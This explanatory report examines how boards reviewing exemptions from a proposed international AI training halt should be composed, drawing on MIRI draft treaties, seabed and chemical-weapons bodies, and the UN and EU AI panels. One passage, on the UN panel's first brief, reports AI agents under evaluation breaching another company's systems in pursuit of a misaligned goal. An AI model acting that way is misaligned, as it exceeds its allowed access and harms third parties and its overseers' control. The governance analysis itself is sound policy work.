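# Who should review requests to exempt AI training runs from an international halt: the composition, expertise and independence of technical boards

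## What is an exemption board, and what would it decide?

An exemption board is a technical body that would review requests for exemptions from an international halt on AI training. The halt, or moratorium, would be an agreement forbidding training runs above a set scale, and an exemption (some drafts call it a carveout) would permit a specific run above that scale. No halt is in force and no exemption board exists. There are a few draft agreements, two of them detailed enough to name the offices that would approve a run. The political debate moved quickly in 2026.

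In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic suggested that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (The Straits Times, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development*, 2026). In July more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies asked for an international framework that could slow development (Hsiao, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, 2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing companies, publicly supported the call (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI*, 2026). Later that month a group of civil society organisations demanded an immediate global moratorium (Media Rights Agenda, *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium*,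 2026).

Governments have agreed on much less. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two countries' disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, as Ng noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

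### Training runs and thresholds

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets or changes these parameters, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit the training data better or earn higher scores on practice tasks. The model's behaviour results from these adjustments rather than from rules written by hand. A frontier training run uses thousands of specialised chips to produce a model near the limit of what AI can do at the time.

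The usual measure of a training run's size is FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese general-purpose language model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

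The main attraction of this number is that a developer can estimate it before a run starts, and inspectors can check it against the chips in the building. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. The relationship between computation and ability also changes as methods improve. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after one year what had taken 3 × 10^24.

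Their draft and an earlier one from the same institute use the same limits. Developers need no permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must report the run beforehand and get approval. The halt forbids training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP or further training an existing one with more than 10^23. People could keep using existing models. Both drafts also restrict research into better training methods and chips, because developers could otherwise keep making progress under the limits.

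Under both drafts, training that breaks the limits without explicit authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Such an attempt can bring sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against the facility. A hospital consortium or a car maker that wants to train a model beyond the limits can therefore do so lawfully only under the exemption clause.

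### Why the drafts leave room for exemptions

A FLOP count measures how much computation goes into a model but not what the model is for. The same 3 × 10^24 operations could produce a general assistant that writes software or a model that only forecasts the weather. Any halt defined by FLOP alone will therefore cover some projects that nobody is worried about.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) deals with this by defining which systems its proposal covers. The proposal targets general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, with 10^25 FLOP as one of the tests, and leaves out narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. An international agency could still approve a general system above that level if its developer could guarantee its safety. The other two drafts apply one limit to every kind of model and then allow carveouts, giving safety evaluations, self-driving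 vehicles and medical technology as examples. But PauseAI's rule would still require somebody to decide whether a proposed system is narrow, which is most of what a carveout reviewer would have to decide.

The civil society statement lists five conditions for ending the moratorium, including independent assessment of models against internationally agreed standards. Meeting those conditions would lift the halt for everyone, whereas an exemption allows one training run to proceed while the halt stays in place.

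### Approval in the two MIRI drafts

Both detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This draft would create an agency with a conference of all member states, an Executive Council of 15 states and a technical secretariat under a Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would automatically have council seats, and the conference would elect the other ten.

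Under If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would go as follows:

1. The state reports the run before it starts, with the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and gives agency staff supervised access to the data.
2. The agency has 30 days to respond, and silence counts as approval. It can extend the period by giving notice, as often as it likes, though the state can appeal against excessive delay.
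3. During the run the agency may ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and may order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

The agency can authorise a carveout above 10^24 FLOP only if two thirds of the Executive Council vote for it. If that means two thirds of the full council, ten votes are enough and no state has a veto, so all five permanent members, including the United States and China, could oppose an exemption and be outvoted. The draft still needs to reconcile this rule with its article on the council, which requires two thirds only for appointing or recalling the Director-General and a simple majority for everything else.

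The November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues proposes an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China, and replaces the secretariat with a Coalition Technical Body. Before a run in the middle band can begin, inspectors representing each country must approve it in writing while at the training facility. Either side may refuse or demand changes. The inspectors also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. If a reviewer does nothing for 30 days, the run can proceed under the book treaty but not under the November draft.

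For a carveout above 10^24 FLOP, the Director-General judges whether the activity is safe, the technical body authorises it, and either country can veto the authorisation. The clause on inspectors may also apply, because it covers training runs above 10^22 FLOP with no upper limit. Read literally, it would require both countries' signatures for an exempted run and allow only techniques on the approved list.

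In both drafts, carveouts can also be used more modestly, to give a presumption of approval to a whole class of mid-sized runs, such as those for medical technology.

Neither draft contains much about the people who would do this work. In the book treaty they are agency staff. Each state sends a representative to one division of the secretariat, Research Controls, which defines forbidden research but does not review training runs. Lists of inspectors acceptable to both sides appear only in the rules on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The November draft repeats these arrangements and adds the American and Chinese inspectors for mid-sized runs. These inspectors represent their governments, and the draft does not require them to know about machine learning. In a comment on disputes, Scher and colleagues mention inspections by experts who understand cutting-edge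 AI, but the clauses on training contain no such requirement.

The same clauses don't address conflicts of interest, so an inspector could own shares in the applicant, or in its main competitor, without breaking them. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, and needs no stated qualification. The drafters leave a great deal to later annexes, and they point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also left the details of inspection to separate agreements. But the gap is still large, because under the November draft a single official's view of what is safe can allow a run of any size unless the United States or China objects.

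### Is the run safe, and is it necessary?

For example, a developer might ask reviewers to approve a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that predicts drug side effects. It says that existing models cannot do the job and that the new model will not develop dangerous general abilities. The run would be three times the limit. It would also be as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, so its size doesn't show that the result would be a narrow medical tool.

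The developer's two statements answer different questions. The one about existing models concerns necessity, and the one about general abilities concerns safety.

On safety, the board would want to know what the finished model could do, whether the developer could keep control of it, and whether somebody could steal it. Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before it is trained, which is the reason Scher and colleagues give for using FLOP limits. The board would have to judge probabilities from indirect evidence: what the training data contain, how earlier models of similar size and design turned out, and which tests the developer will run at each checkpoint. It should also notice what the developer has left out. The application, as it stands, does not address the risk that a model good at predicting which molecules harm the body might help someone find harmful ones. Such a model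 could be dangerous without having any general abilities.

Much of the necessity question is easier because the board can test it before the proposed training run begins. It can ask how well existing models do on the same task, whether the developer has tried adapting one of them with less than 10^23 FLOP (which both drafts permit once reviewers approve), and whether a new model trained with just under 10^24 FLOP would be much less accurate. Reviewers can also estimate how many patients a better model might spare from harm, but deciding how much risk to everyone else that benefit would justify is a value judgment, not a technical one.

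Under both MIRI drafts, the Director-General has to deem an activity safe, but no clause requires anyone to find that the run is needed. Need matters because reviewers will in practice be accepting some risk, and it is reasonable to accept more of it for a medicine than for a slightly better advertising model. If reviewers could be certain that a run was harmless, its developer arguably should not have to justify it to an international agency. Considering need also saves work. If an existing model predicts a drug's side effects well enough, the board can refuse the application without having to decide whether the new run is safe, which is harder.

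### Two ways to be wrong

A board can approve a dangerous run or refuse a harmless one. A little arithmetic shows how the two errors trade off. Let p be the probability that the run is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous run goes ahead, and B the benefit lost if the board refuses a harmless one. Approval has an expected cost of p × L, and refusal an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Approval is the better choice only when

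p < B / (B + L).

If the possible loss is a thousand times the benefit, the board should approve a training run only when it puts the chance of danger below about one in a thousand. If the loss is a million times the benefit, the threshold is about one in a million, and no test of an untrained model is nearly that precise. This is roughly why people who count human extinction among the possible losses want very few exemptions. Scher and colleagues, who regard a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, set their thresholds low on purpose. The benefit also depends on whether the run is necessary. If an existing model can do the same job, the benefit is close to zero, and so is the chance of danger the board should accept.

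A mistaken refusal is also easier to repair than a mistaken approval. The developer of the side-effects model can reapply with a smaller design or better evidence. A dangerous model is harder to undo once trained, and Scher and colleagues note that governments would then have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. Checkpoints and pause orders reduce this problem by letting a board stop a run partway, but only if the danger becomes apparent before training ends.

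The harm done by refusals is easy to overlook. Patients who suffer a side effect that a blocked model would have predicted will never trace it to the board's decision, so a cautious board will hear few complaints from the people it has harmed. Governments may complain more, and a state whose useful projects keep failing review has a reason to leave the agreement. Under the November draft, it can do so on 12 months' notice, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Enough wrongful refusals could therefore bring back the unrestricted training that the halt was meant to stop.

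### Advising and deciding

An exemption board could grant or refuse permission itself, or it could report its findings to somebody else, who may ignore them. The board in Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill of September 2026, would only advise. The bill would pause advanced AI development in the United States until Congress sets safety rules, and would create a cabinet-level agency to regulate it, MeriTalk reported. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office describes a board of AI experts who would give independent scientific and technical advice. The agency would have the powers to monitor AI systems and to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

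The Director-General in the MIRI drafts falls somewhere between the two roles. A finding that an activity is safe does not guarantee an exemption, because the council can vote it down in the book treaty and either country can veto it in the November draft. But if the Director-General finds the activity unsafe, neither draft expressly lets the council reverse the finding.

That is true at least where the clause requires a finding. The November text allows carveouts for "medical technology, and other activities deemed safe by the Director-General". The phrase "deemed safe by the Director-General" may apply to everything on the list, or only to the "other activities". If it applies to everything, the Director-General must judge whether the side-effects model is safe. If it applies only to the other activities, the model qualifies as medical technology, and the technical body could authorise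 a run three times the limit without anyone having found it safe.

An advisory board can also report that the evidence is inconclusive, which may well be the honest answer for the side-effects model. A deciding board would have to approve or refuse the request, so it would need a rule for what to do when its members cannot tell.

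## Should seats go to state delegates, experts or independent members?

Both MIRI drafts let governments make the final decision on an exemption. Under Senator Sanders's bill, experts would advise but not vote. A board could also consist of independent members, who take orders from neither governments nor companies. These categories overlap, because a government can send a machine-learning researcher as its delegate, and an expert may be independent or may work for the applicant. The practical differences are who picks a member, who can instruct that member and who pays the salary.

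### State delegates

The main argument for state delegates is that each vote has a government's backing. If China's delegate approves an American company's drug model, China can hardly describe the same training run later as an attempt to build superintelligence. This matters a great deal under an agreement whose last resort is military action. Governments can also recall a delegate who votes badly, and voters in democracies can remove the government.

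States that build no frontier models have a claim to seats too. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a 2026 National University of Singapore commentary by two people who took part in the UN's AI advisory body, argues that AI governance also concerns countries whose schools, hospitals and labour markets AI will change. It would let companies speak but not set the terms. The commentary defends a UN forum for discussion, which has no licensing role, but its argument applies more strongly to exemptions because a dangerous model could harm people in countries that had no say in approving it.

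But delegates vote as their governments instruct them, and those instructions may have little to do with the training run. A government might approve a rival's model in return for looser export controls on chips, or block it over an unrelated dispute. Similar pressures affect the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. *Managing conflicts of interest at the International Seabed Authority*, a study by Hannah Lily and Robert Forster for the anti-corruption research centre U4, points out that trade relations, diplomatic protocol and fear of retaliation can make states reluctant to regulate one another. The Authority also works by consensus, so one state can hold up a decision that nearly all the others support.

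State seats don't keep companies out, either. Gerard Barron, chief executive of the Canadian seabed-mining firm The Metals Company, attended the Authority's talks as a representative of Nauru, which sponsors one of the firm's licences, according to Climate Home News' *Mining industry representatives join government delegations at UN talks*. U4 notes that in 2022 the president of the Authority's Council, its 36-state executive body, also headed an exploration contractor. A government that wants its own AI company to win could easily put that company's staff in its delegation.

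### Experts and the seabed commission

An expert can check what the applicant claims. For the drug side-effects model, someone who has trained models on molecular data could tell whether the developer had seriously tried to adapt an existing model. A diplomat would have to rely on the developer's account or ask someone else.

The International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a board of experts dating from the 1990s, reviews applications to explore for minerals, checks contractors' annual reports and makes recommendations to the Council. Member states nominate candidates, and the Council elects members for five-year terms, renewable once. The Authority's *Procedures for the election in 2016 of the members* (2015) lists the relevant fields as mineral exploration, mining and processing, oceanology, protection of the marine environment, and the economics or law of ocean mining.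 The Council must try to cover all these fields while taking account of geography and special interests.

Geography has had the larger effect on the commission's size. The law of the sea convention provides for 15 members, but the Council created 22 seats in 1996, 24 in 2001 and 25 in 2006. The secretariat said the Council wanted to avoid a vote and accommodate late nominations. According to the International Seabed Authority, the Council elected 41 members for the term that began in 2023. Hassanali, Gaebel and Harden-Davies (2025), in *Considerations in the set up and functioning*, attribute the growth mainly to politics. Hassanali sits on the commission. They add that the commission's workload has also grown, but that it had reported working effectively with 24 members.

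Adding seats did not balance the members' skills. In 2015, ten of the 24 members specialised in mineral resources, two in the marine environment and one in economics. Before the election for the 2023 term, the Authority published a list of the expertise it wanted and pointed out which fields had too few members. Hassanali and colleagues report that the number of environmental specialists then rose. An exemption board could easily do the same.

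Members also have to attend meetings. At the International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, average attendance stayed between 72% and 80% from 2002 to 2015, and some elected members never came. According to the *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026), 33 members took part in the session of February and March 2026, which the commission considered a significant increase. They split into three working groups, covering geology and technology, law and finance, and the environment, and sent written questions to the applicants. They spent much of the two weeks on eight requests to extend exploration contracts, finished reviewing six and recommended approving all six. The commission meets twice a year, which would be too slow for most AI developers.

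Critics of the commission object to its secrecy and to the role of money. It meets in private unless it decides otherwise, which it very rarely does. Germany complained about this in 2022, according to Mother Jones' *UN Seabed-Mining Watchdog Doing Business “Behind Closed Doors”* (2022). U4 accepts that privacy may shield members from political pressure, but objects that the commission publishes only very brief reports and that the Authority generally gives no reasons for its decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the experts found an application convincing or merely acceptable to their governments.

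The convention forbids commission members any financial interest in exploring or mining the international seabed, and each signs a declaration to that effect. Yet Mother Jones reported that a fifth of the 30 members in 2022 worked for contractors. More recently, U4 found that the German, Korean and Japanese members listed employers that hold exploration contracts, with no apparent consequence. Members had asked in 2013 what the ban covered, but a year later they decided that the existing rule was satisfactory and that compliance was primarily up to each member. According to U4, contractors also have their own annual meeting with the secretariat and commission members, which non-governmental observers cannot attend.

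Some of these ties are to state-owned bodies, which hold most of the contracts. One such contractor is Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences and Natural Resources. A member who works for such an institute may have an employer that is both a government body and an applicant. The equivalent on an exemption board would be a scientist from a national AI laboratory that wants to train a model above the limit.

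Hassanali and colleagues also point out that everyone understands commission members to serve in a personal capacity, but neither the convention nor the commission's rules of procedure make this explicit. The newer agreement on biodiversity in the high seas requires members of its scientific body to serve in their "expert capacity and in the best interests of the Agreement". Such a clause won't stop a government from trying to instruct its nominee, but it gives the nominee a reason to refuse.

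### Independent members and the chemical weapons body

When the United States and China disagree about a training run, each will discount what the other's experts say. A finding by someone who answers to neither is more likely to persuade both. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) seeks this benefit by dividing its work among separate bodies under *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

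An Executive Council of 41 states makes the political decisions. All the member states elect it for two-year terms, and 16 of the seats normally go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. A substantive decision needs the votes of two thirds of all council members, or 28, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

A Technical Secretariat of inspectors, scientists and other staff, headed by a Director-General, carries out the inspections. The Director-General and staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside source, and the member states promise not to influence them. The Director-General must put competence and integrity first when hiring, but must also recruit from a wide range of countries. A Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts gives specialised advice. The Director-General appoints its members after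 consulting governments, which can suggest candidates.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that its conference, council and secretariat, including their names, are borrowed from the OPCW. Its article on the agency's organs omits the ban on staff taking outside instructions and the scientific board, which make the OPCW's staff and advisers independent. Both would be easy to add.

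Independent staff and experts at the OPCW have limited power. The Scientific Advisory Board can only advise. If inspectors suspect a violation and cannot resolve the matter with the country concerned, the secretariat must inform the Executive Council. The council then decides whether to ask the country to put things right or to refer the case to the United Nations.

Staying current would be harder in AI than in chemistry. A researcher who leaves a developer to become independent loses access to its unpublished methods, and after two years may be reviewing techniques that nobody uses any more. Members also need time to learn the job. Several long-serving members of the seabed commission told Hassanali and colleagues that they had needed a few years to become fully proficient.

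A ban on instructions also doesn't guarantee that an official will look impartial. The Los Angeles Times' *A gold rush in the deep sea raises questions about the authority* (2022) reports that Michael Lodge, then the Seabed Authority's secretary-general, appeared in a promotional video for the mining company DeepGreen Metals while it was seeking investors. Former members of the Authority's staff objected. In the Los Angeles Times' *Statements provided by attorney for International Seabed Authority* (2022), the Authority replied that it had little control over how third parties used the images. Funding is a more basic problem, because the Authority expects to fund itself from mining revenue eventually, which U4 sees as an incentive to favour mining. An exemption board that depended on fees from successful applicants would have the same incentive to favour them.

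### Is "safe enough" a technical question?

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how experts can influence governments. His 1992 essay described "epistemic communities", which are networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for testing claims and a policy goal. Governments that are unsure of their interests turn to such a network and may adopt similar policies as a result. Haas had earlier studied pollution control in the Mediterranean, where governments took stronger measures after marine scientists and their allies gained influence in national administrations.

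Giving seats to experts works when the experts agree, but AI researchers disagree about the danger the halt is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A board drawn from these researchers and one drawn from the rest could reach opposite conclusions about the same application, so whoever chose the experts would have considerable influence over the decision.

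In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the scientists who advise American regulators on chemicals, drugs and pollution. She doubted that advisers only supply facts. The science is usually unfinished and the agency has a deadline, so advisers must judge which studies to trust and how much uncertainty to tolerate. They also negotiate with officials over where science stops and policy starts. In her account, advice held up better when advisers and officials had worked out that boundary together than when somebody tried to impose a strict separation.

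An exemption board would face such choices constantly. If a partly trained model failed a test of its ability to design toxins, one competent reviewer might take this as evidence of safety, while another might suspect that the test was too weak to bring out the ability.

Experts can try to estimate how likely a training run is to be dangerous, but weighing the possible loss against the benefit is a question of values. A machine-learning researcher has no special skill at that and might do no better than a nurse.

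The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that accepting a scientific claim involves a value judgement, because how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. On this view, a reviewer who writes "this run is safe" has already judged how much risk is acceptable. Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject claims, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others.

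Rudner anticipated this answer and thought the same problem would arise again, because settling on a probability means accepting a claim about the evidence. Weather forecasters can largely avoid this difficulty by checking their probabilities against thousands of past days, but nobody has a record of thousands of frontier training runs, some of them catastrophic. Whether a reviewer reports one chance in ten thousand or one in a million will therefore depend heavily on assumptions the reviewer chose.

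### Experts assess, states decide

Even so, Jeffrey's answer suggests a sensible division of labour, in which experts report what a run might produce and how sure they are, and governments decide whether to accept the risk. The International Seabed Authority is attempting this with its environmental limits. It says a group of experts is working on the effects of toxic substances, sediment, noise and light, and that the group's report should leave room for the Council to weigh social and economic considerations when it decides how much harm is acceptable. The commission expects to make its recommendation in 2027. Until then, nobody can tell whether the Council will debate the level of harm or simply adopt the experts' numbers.

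The division is already weak for mining contracts, where the states formally decide but the commission's advice is close to final. Refusing a contract takes a two-thirds vote of the Council, including a majority in each of its chambers, which are groups of states with particular interests. One chamber consists of the four largest investors in seabed mining, so two of them can block a refusal that the other 34 Council members want. U4 also found that the Council often does not see information about contractors' performance and has never held a vote on a contract.

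Much of this follows from the voting rule rather than from any special influence of experts. At the Seabed Authority, a divided Council results in approval. The book treaty requires a vote in favour of an exemption, by two thirds under the article on training or by a simple majority if the general rule in the article on the council applies, so a deadlocked council results in refusal. The November draft is closer to the seabed model in this respect, because the technical body's authorisation stands unless one of the two governments vetoes it. A government that never reads the file therefore approves it in effect, but the power of either government to stop a run alone is a much stronger check than the Seabed Authority has.

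The line between technical and political questions has moved at the OPCW. The organisation's fact-finding mission in Syria could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint investigation with the UN could name those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the member states voted by 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify perpetrators. Governments had decided to treat a politically explosive question as one for investigators, even though the chemistry had not changed, much as one would expect from Jasanoff's account.

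A treaty can keep the experts' technical assessment separate from the governments' value judgement, but creating two bodies is not enough. The governments need to see the evidence and the experts' disagreements, and an exemption should require them to vote for it. If they receive only a recommendation, and silence counts as consent, the experts will end up making the value judgement as well.

### Paired inspectors and mixed benches

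The American and Chinese inspectors in the November draft are a different kind of hybrid. Each government relies on its own inspectors, so nobody has to find neutral ones. Scher and colleagues point to the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which also left verification to the parties.

Requiring two approvals also makes wrongful approvals rarer and wrongful refusals more common, which is a good trade for a board that fears catastrophe far more than delay. Suppose each inspector would wrongly approve one dangerous run in ten and wrongly refuse one harmless run in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Both would approve a dangerous run only 1% of the time, but at least one would refuse a harmless run 19% of the time.

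Inspectors paired from two rival countries may well make the same mistakes, though. If both rely on the same safety test, they will miss the same danger. Either can also refuse a harmless run to slow down a competitor. They may also agree to approve each other's projects, since nobody from a third country would be there to object. Pairing therefore protects everyone else less than it protects the two rivals from each other.

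A mixed board would seat state delegates, experts and independent members together, so that an expert could contradict a delegate before the vote. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a cautious version for the UN's scientific panel on AI. Companies and civil society groups would have separate advisory councils, and each working group could include up to three experts with ties to industry. Such a cap brings in current knowledge without giving industry a majority, provided that the groups are large enough. The UN panel only assesses evidence, so a board with the power to approve training runs would have reason to be stricter.

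The number of seats also needs a limit. For the scientific body of the high seas agreement, Hassanali and colleagues suggest 26 members: five from each of the UN's five regional groups and one with expertise in the traditional knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities. If a region nominated too many people, the member states would hold a ballot instead of adding seats. An exemption board could combine regional quotas with a published list of the skills it lacked, though it might struggle to find five qualified reviewers in every region.

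Other proposals differ mainly in how much power they give to technical bodies. In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, proposed giving them the most. Under its Conditional AI Safety Treaty, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large models and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The assessors would therefore also decide how much risk is acceptable. Many of the existing institutes belong to governments, so states might have more influence than the arrangement suggests.

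An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, starts from China's July 2025 proposal for a world AI organisation and compares four organisational models. It favours an organisation of governments in which experts and civil society take part. This is close to the OPCW's design, but with more participation from outside government.

The MIRI drafts also let the Director-General change the FLOP limits at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. MIRI explains that the council in the November draft acts by unanimous consensus, so both countries must agree. For exemptions, this power would be safer if technical staff could use it only to stop a run immediately, and only the governments could allow a run to start or resume.

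## Who sits on AI review bodies today?

No existing AI body can license a training run, and neither could the bodies that American lawmakers proposed in 2026. The United Nations has a scientific panel that writes reports, and the European Union has created one to advise its AI regulator. Bills in the US Congress would add a board to design safety tests and private organisations to check developers' precautions. An exemption board would need many of the same people as these bodies, so their membership rules show whom governments have been willing to trust to judge frontier AI.

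### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation. It excludes UN employees but not people who work for governments or AI companies.

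An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then proposed 40 people for the 40 seats. Governments could nominate candidates and vote on his list, but they could not choose from a longer one.

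The UN General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Its speaker complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer. The panel can work without American support because it only writes reports, but an exemption board would need that support because many of the developers it would have to judge are American.

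Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists one Russian, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank who also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Sberbank is a state-controlled bank that trains its own language models. A seat held in a personal capacity can therefore go to an employee of a state-controlled AI developer, much as on the seabed commission.

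Four other members have their main jobs at large American technology companies (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce), as Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic, and most are university professors. The limit of two members per affiliation applies to each company separately, so it does not cap the total number from industry. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) had suggested a stricter arrangement, with a core of experts who had no ties to industry or government.

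The limit on nationality is also weaker than it looks. The panel lists only two members under the United States, but six others listed under Iran, Italy, Latvia, the Philippines, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Senegal hold posts there at universities or at Salesforce. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* raises the opposite concern, that the two limits may keep out world-class researchers. That would be a bigger problem for an exemption board, since most people who have trained a frontier model work for a few companies in the United States and China.

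Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a dispute over what the panel should be independent of. The bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from big technology companies, but the resolution provides little. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and keep doing so as members, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. It has no rule on recusal or on removing a member who hides an interest.

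The governments could not agree on detailed rules of procedure, so they left the panel's chairs to write them. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, a meeting of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest. Letting panel members write their own rules protects them from governments, but it also lets members with conflicts of interest decide what counts as a conflict.

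The panel may only assess evidence about civilian AI. It must produce an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any, and it may publish shorter briefs. The panel announced its first brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief covered an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present.

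This is fairly close to what an exemption board would do, except that the board would have to judge before training. It also shows why recusal matters. The panel was assessing an incident at OpenAI, and its members included employees of three of OpenAI's competitors and an employee of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The resolution did not require any of them to recuse themselves.

### Is the UN panel independent?

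The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July, states that members do not represent any government, authority or organisation. It describes its content as a broad consensus and states that members are not expected to endorse every point. A UN press release went further and, in the panel's words, called the members "independent of any government, company or institution". That is hard to accept of a member who draws a salary from Google. Serving in a personal capacity means being free to disagree with the company in a meeting, but a member with that freedom may still have good reason not to use it.

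A week after the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the report had not shown how the panel secures its independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They found no declarations of interest by individual members. The report named its donors, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It did not give the amounts or any conditions attached. The researchers said this was no evidence that anyone had captured the panel and that they did not doubt its members' integrity, but they wanted readers to be able to check for themselves.

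Some of their criticism concerns the panel's evidence. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its statements about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. An exemption board could have the same problem even if none of its members had ever worked in the industry. If the maker of the drug side-effects model ran every test in the file, independent reviewers would mostly be checking the company's reasoning about its own results.

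Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish every member's interests, explain how it settles disagreements and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules for recusal. They also want pooled funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular piece of work, and a clearer separation from the panel's secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy agenda. Virginia Dignum, one of the five authors, disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

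The researchers also asked whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they can when approving the climate panel's summaries line by line. The FAQ, written before the criticism, partly answers this by stating that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval. It also says that members must disclose their interests, but that does not help outsiders who cannot see the disclosures.

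In September the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Byline Times investigated its AI panel's links to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). A link to an investor is usually a weaker tie than a salary from a developer, but it is harder to notice because the panel lists its members' employers on its website.

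### The European Union's panel

By contrast, the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the union, requires a scientific panel whose members are independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A provider is roughly anyone who develops such a system or model and puts it on the market. This rule would exclude the UN panel's members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce.

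The panel can have up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, selects them for their scientific or technical expertise and must consider geographic and gender balance. It set out the detailed rules in a regulation of March 2025 and called for applicants that June. According to the European Commission (2025), the panel is meant to support enforcement of the AI Act and advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

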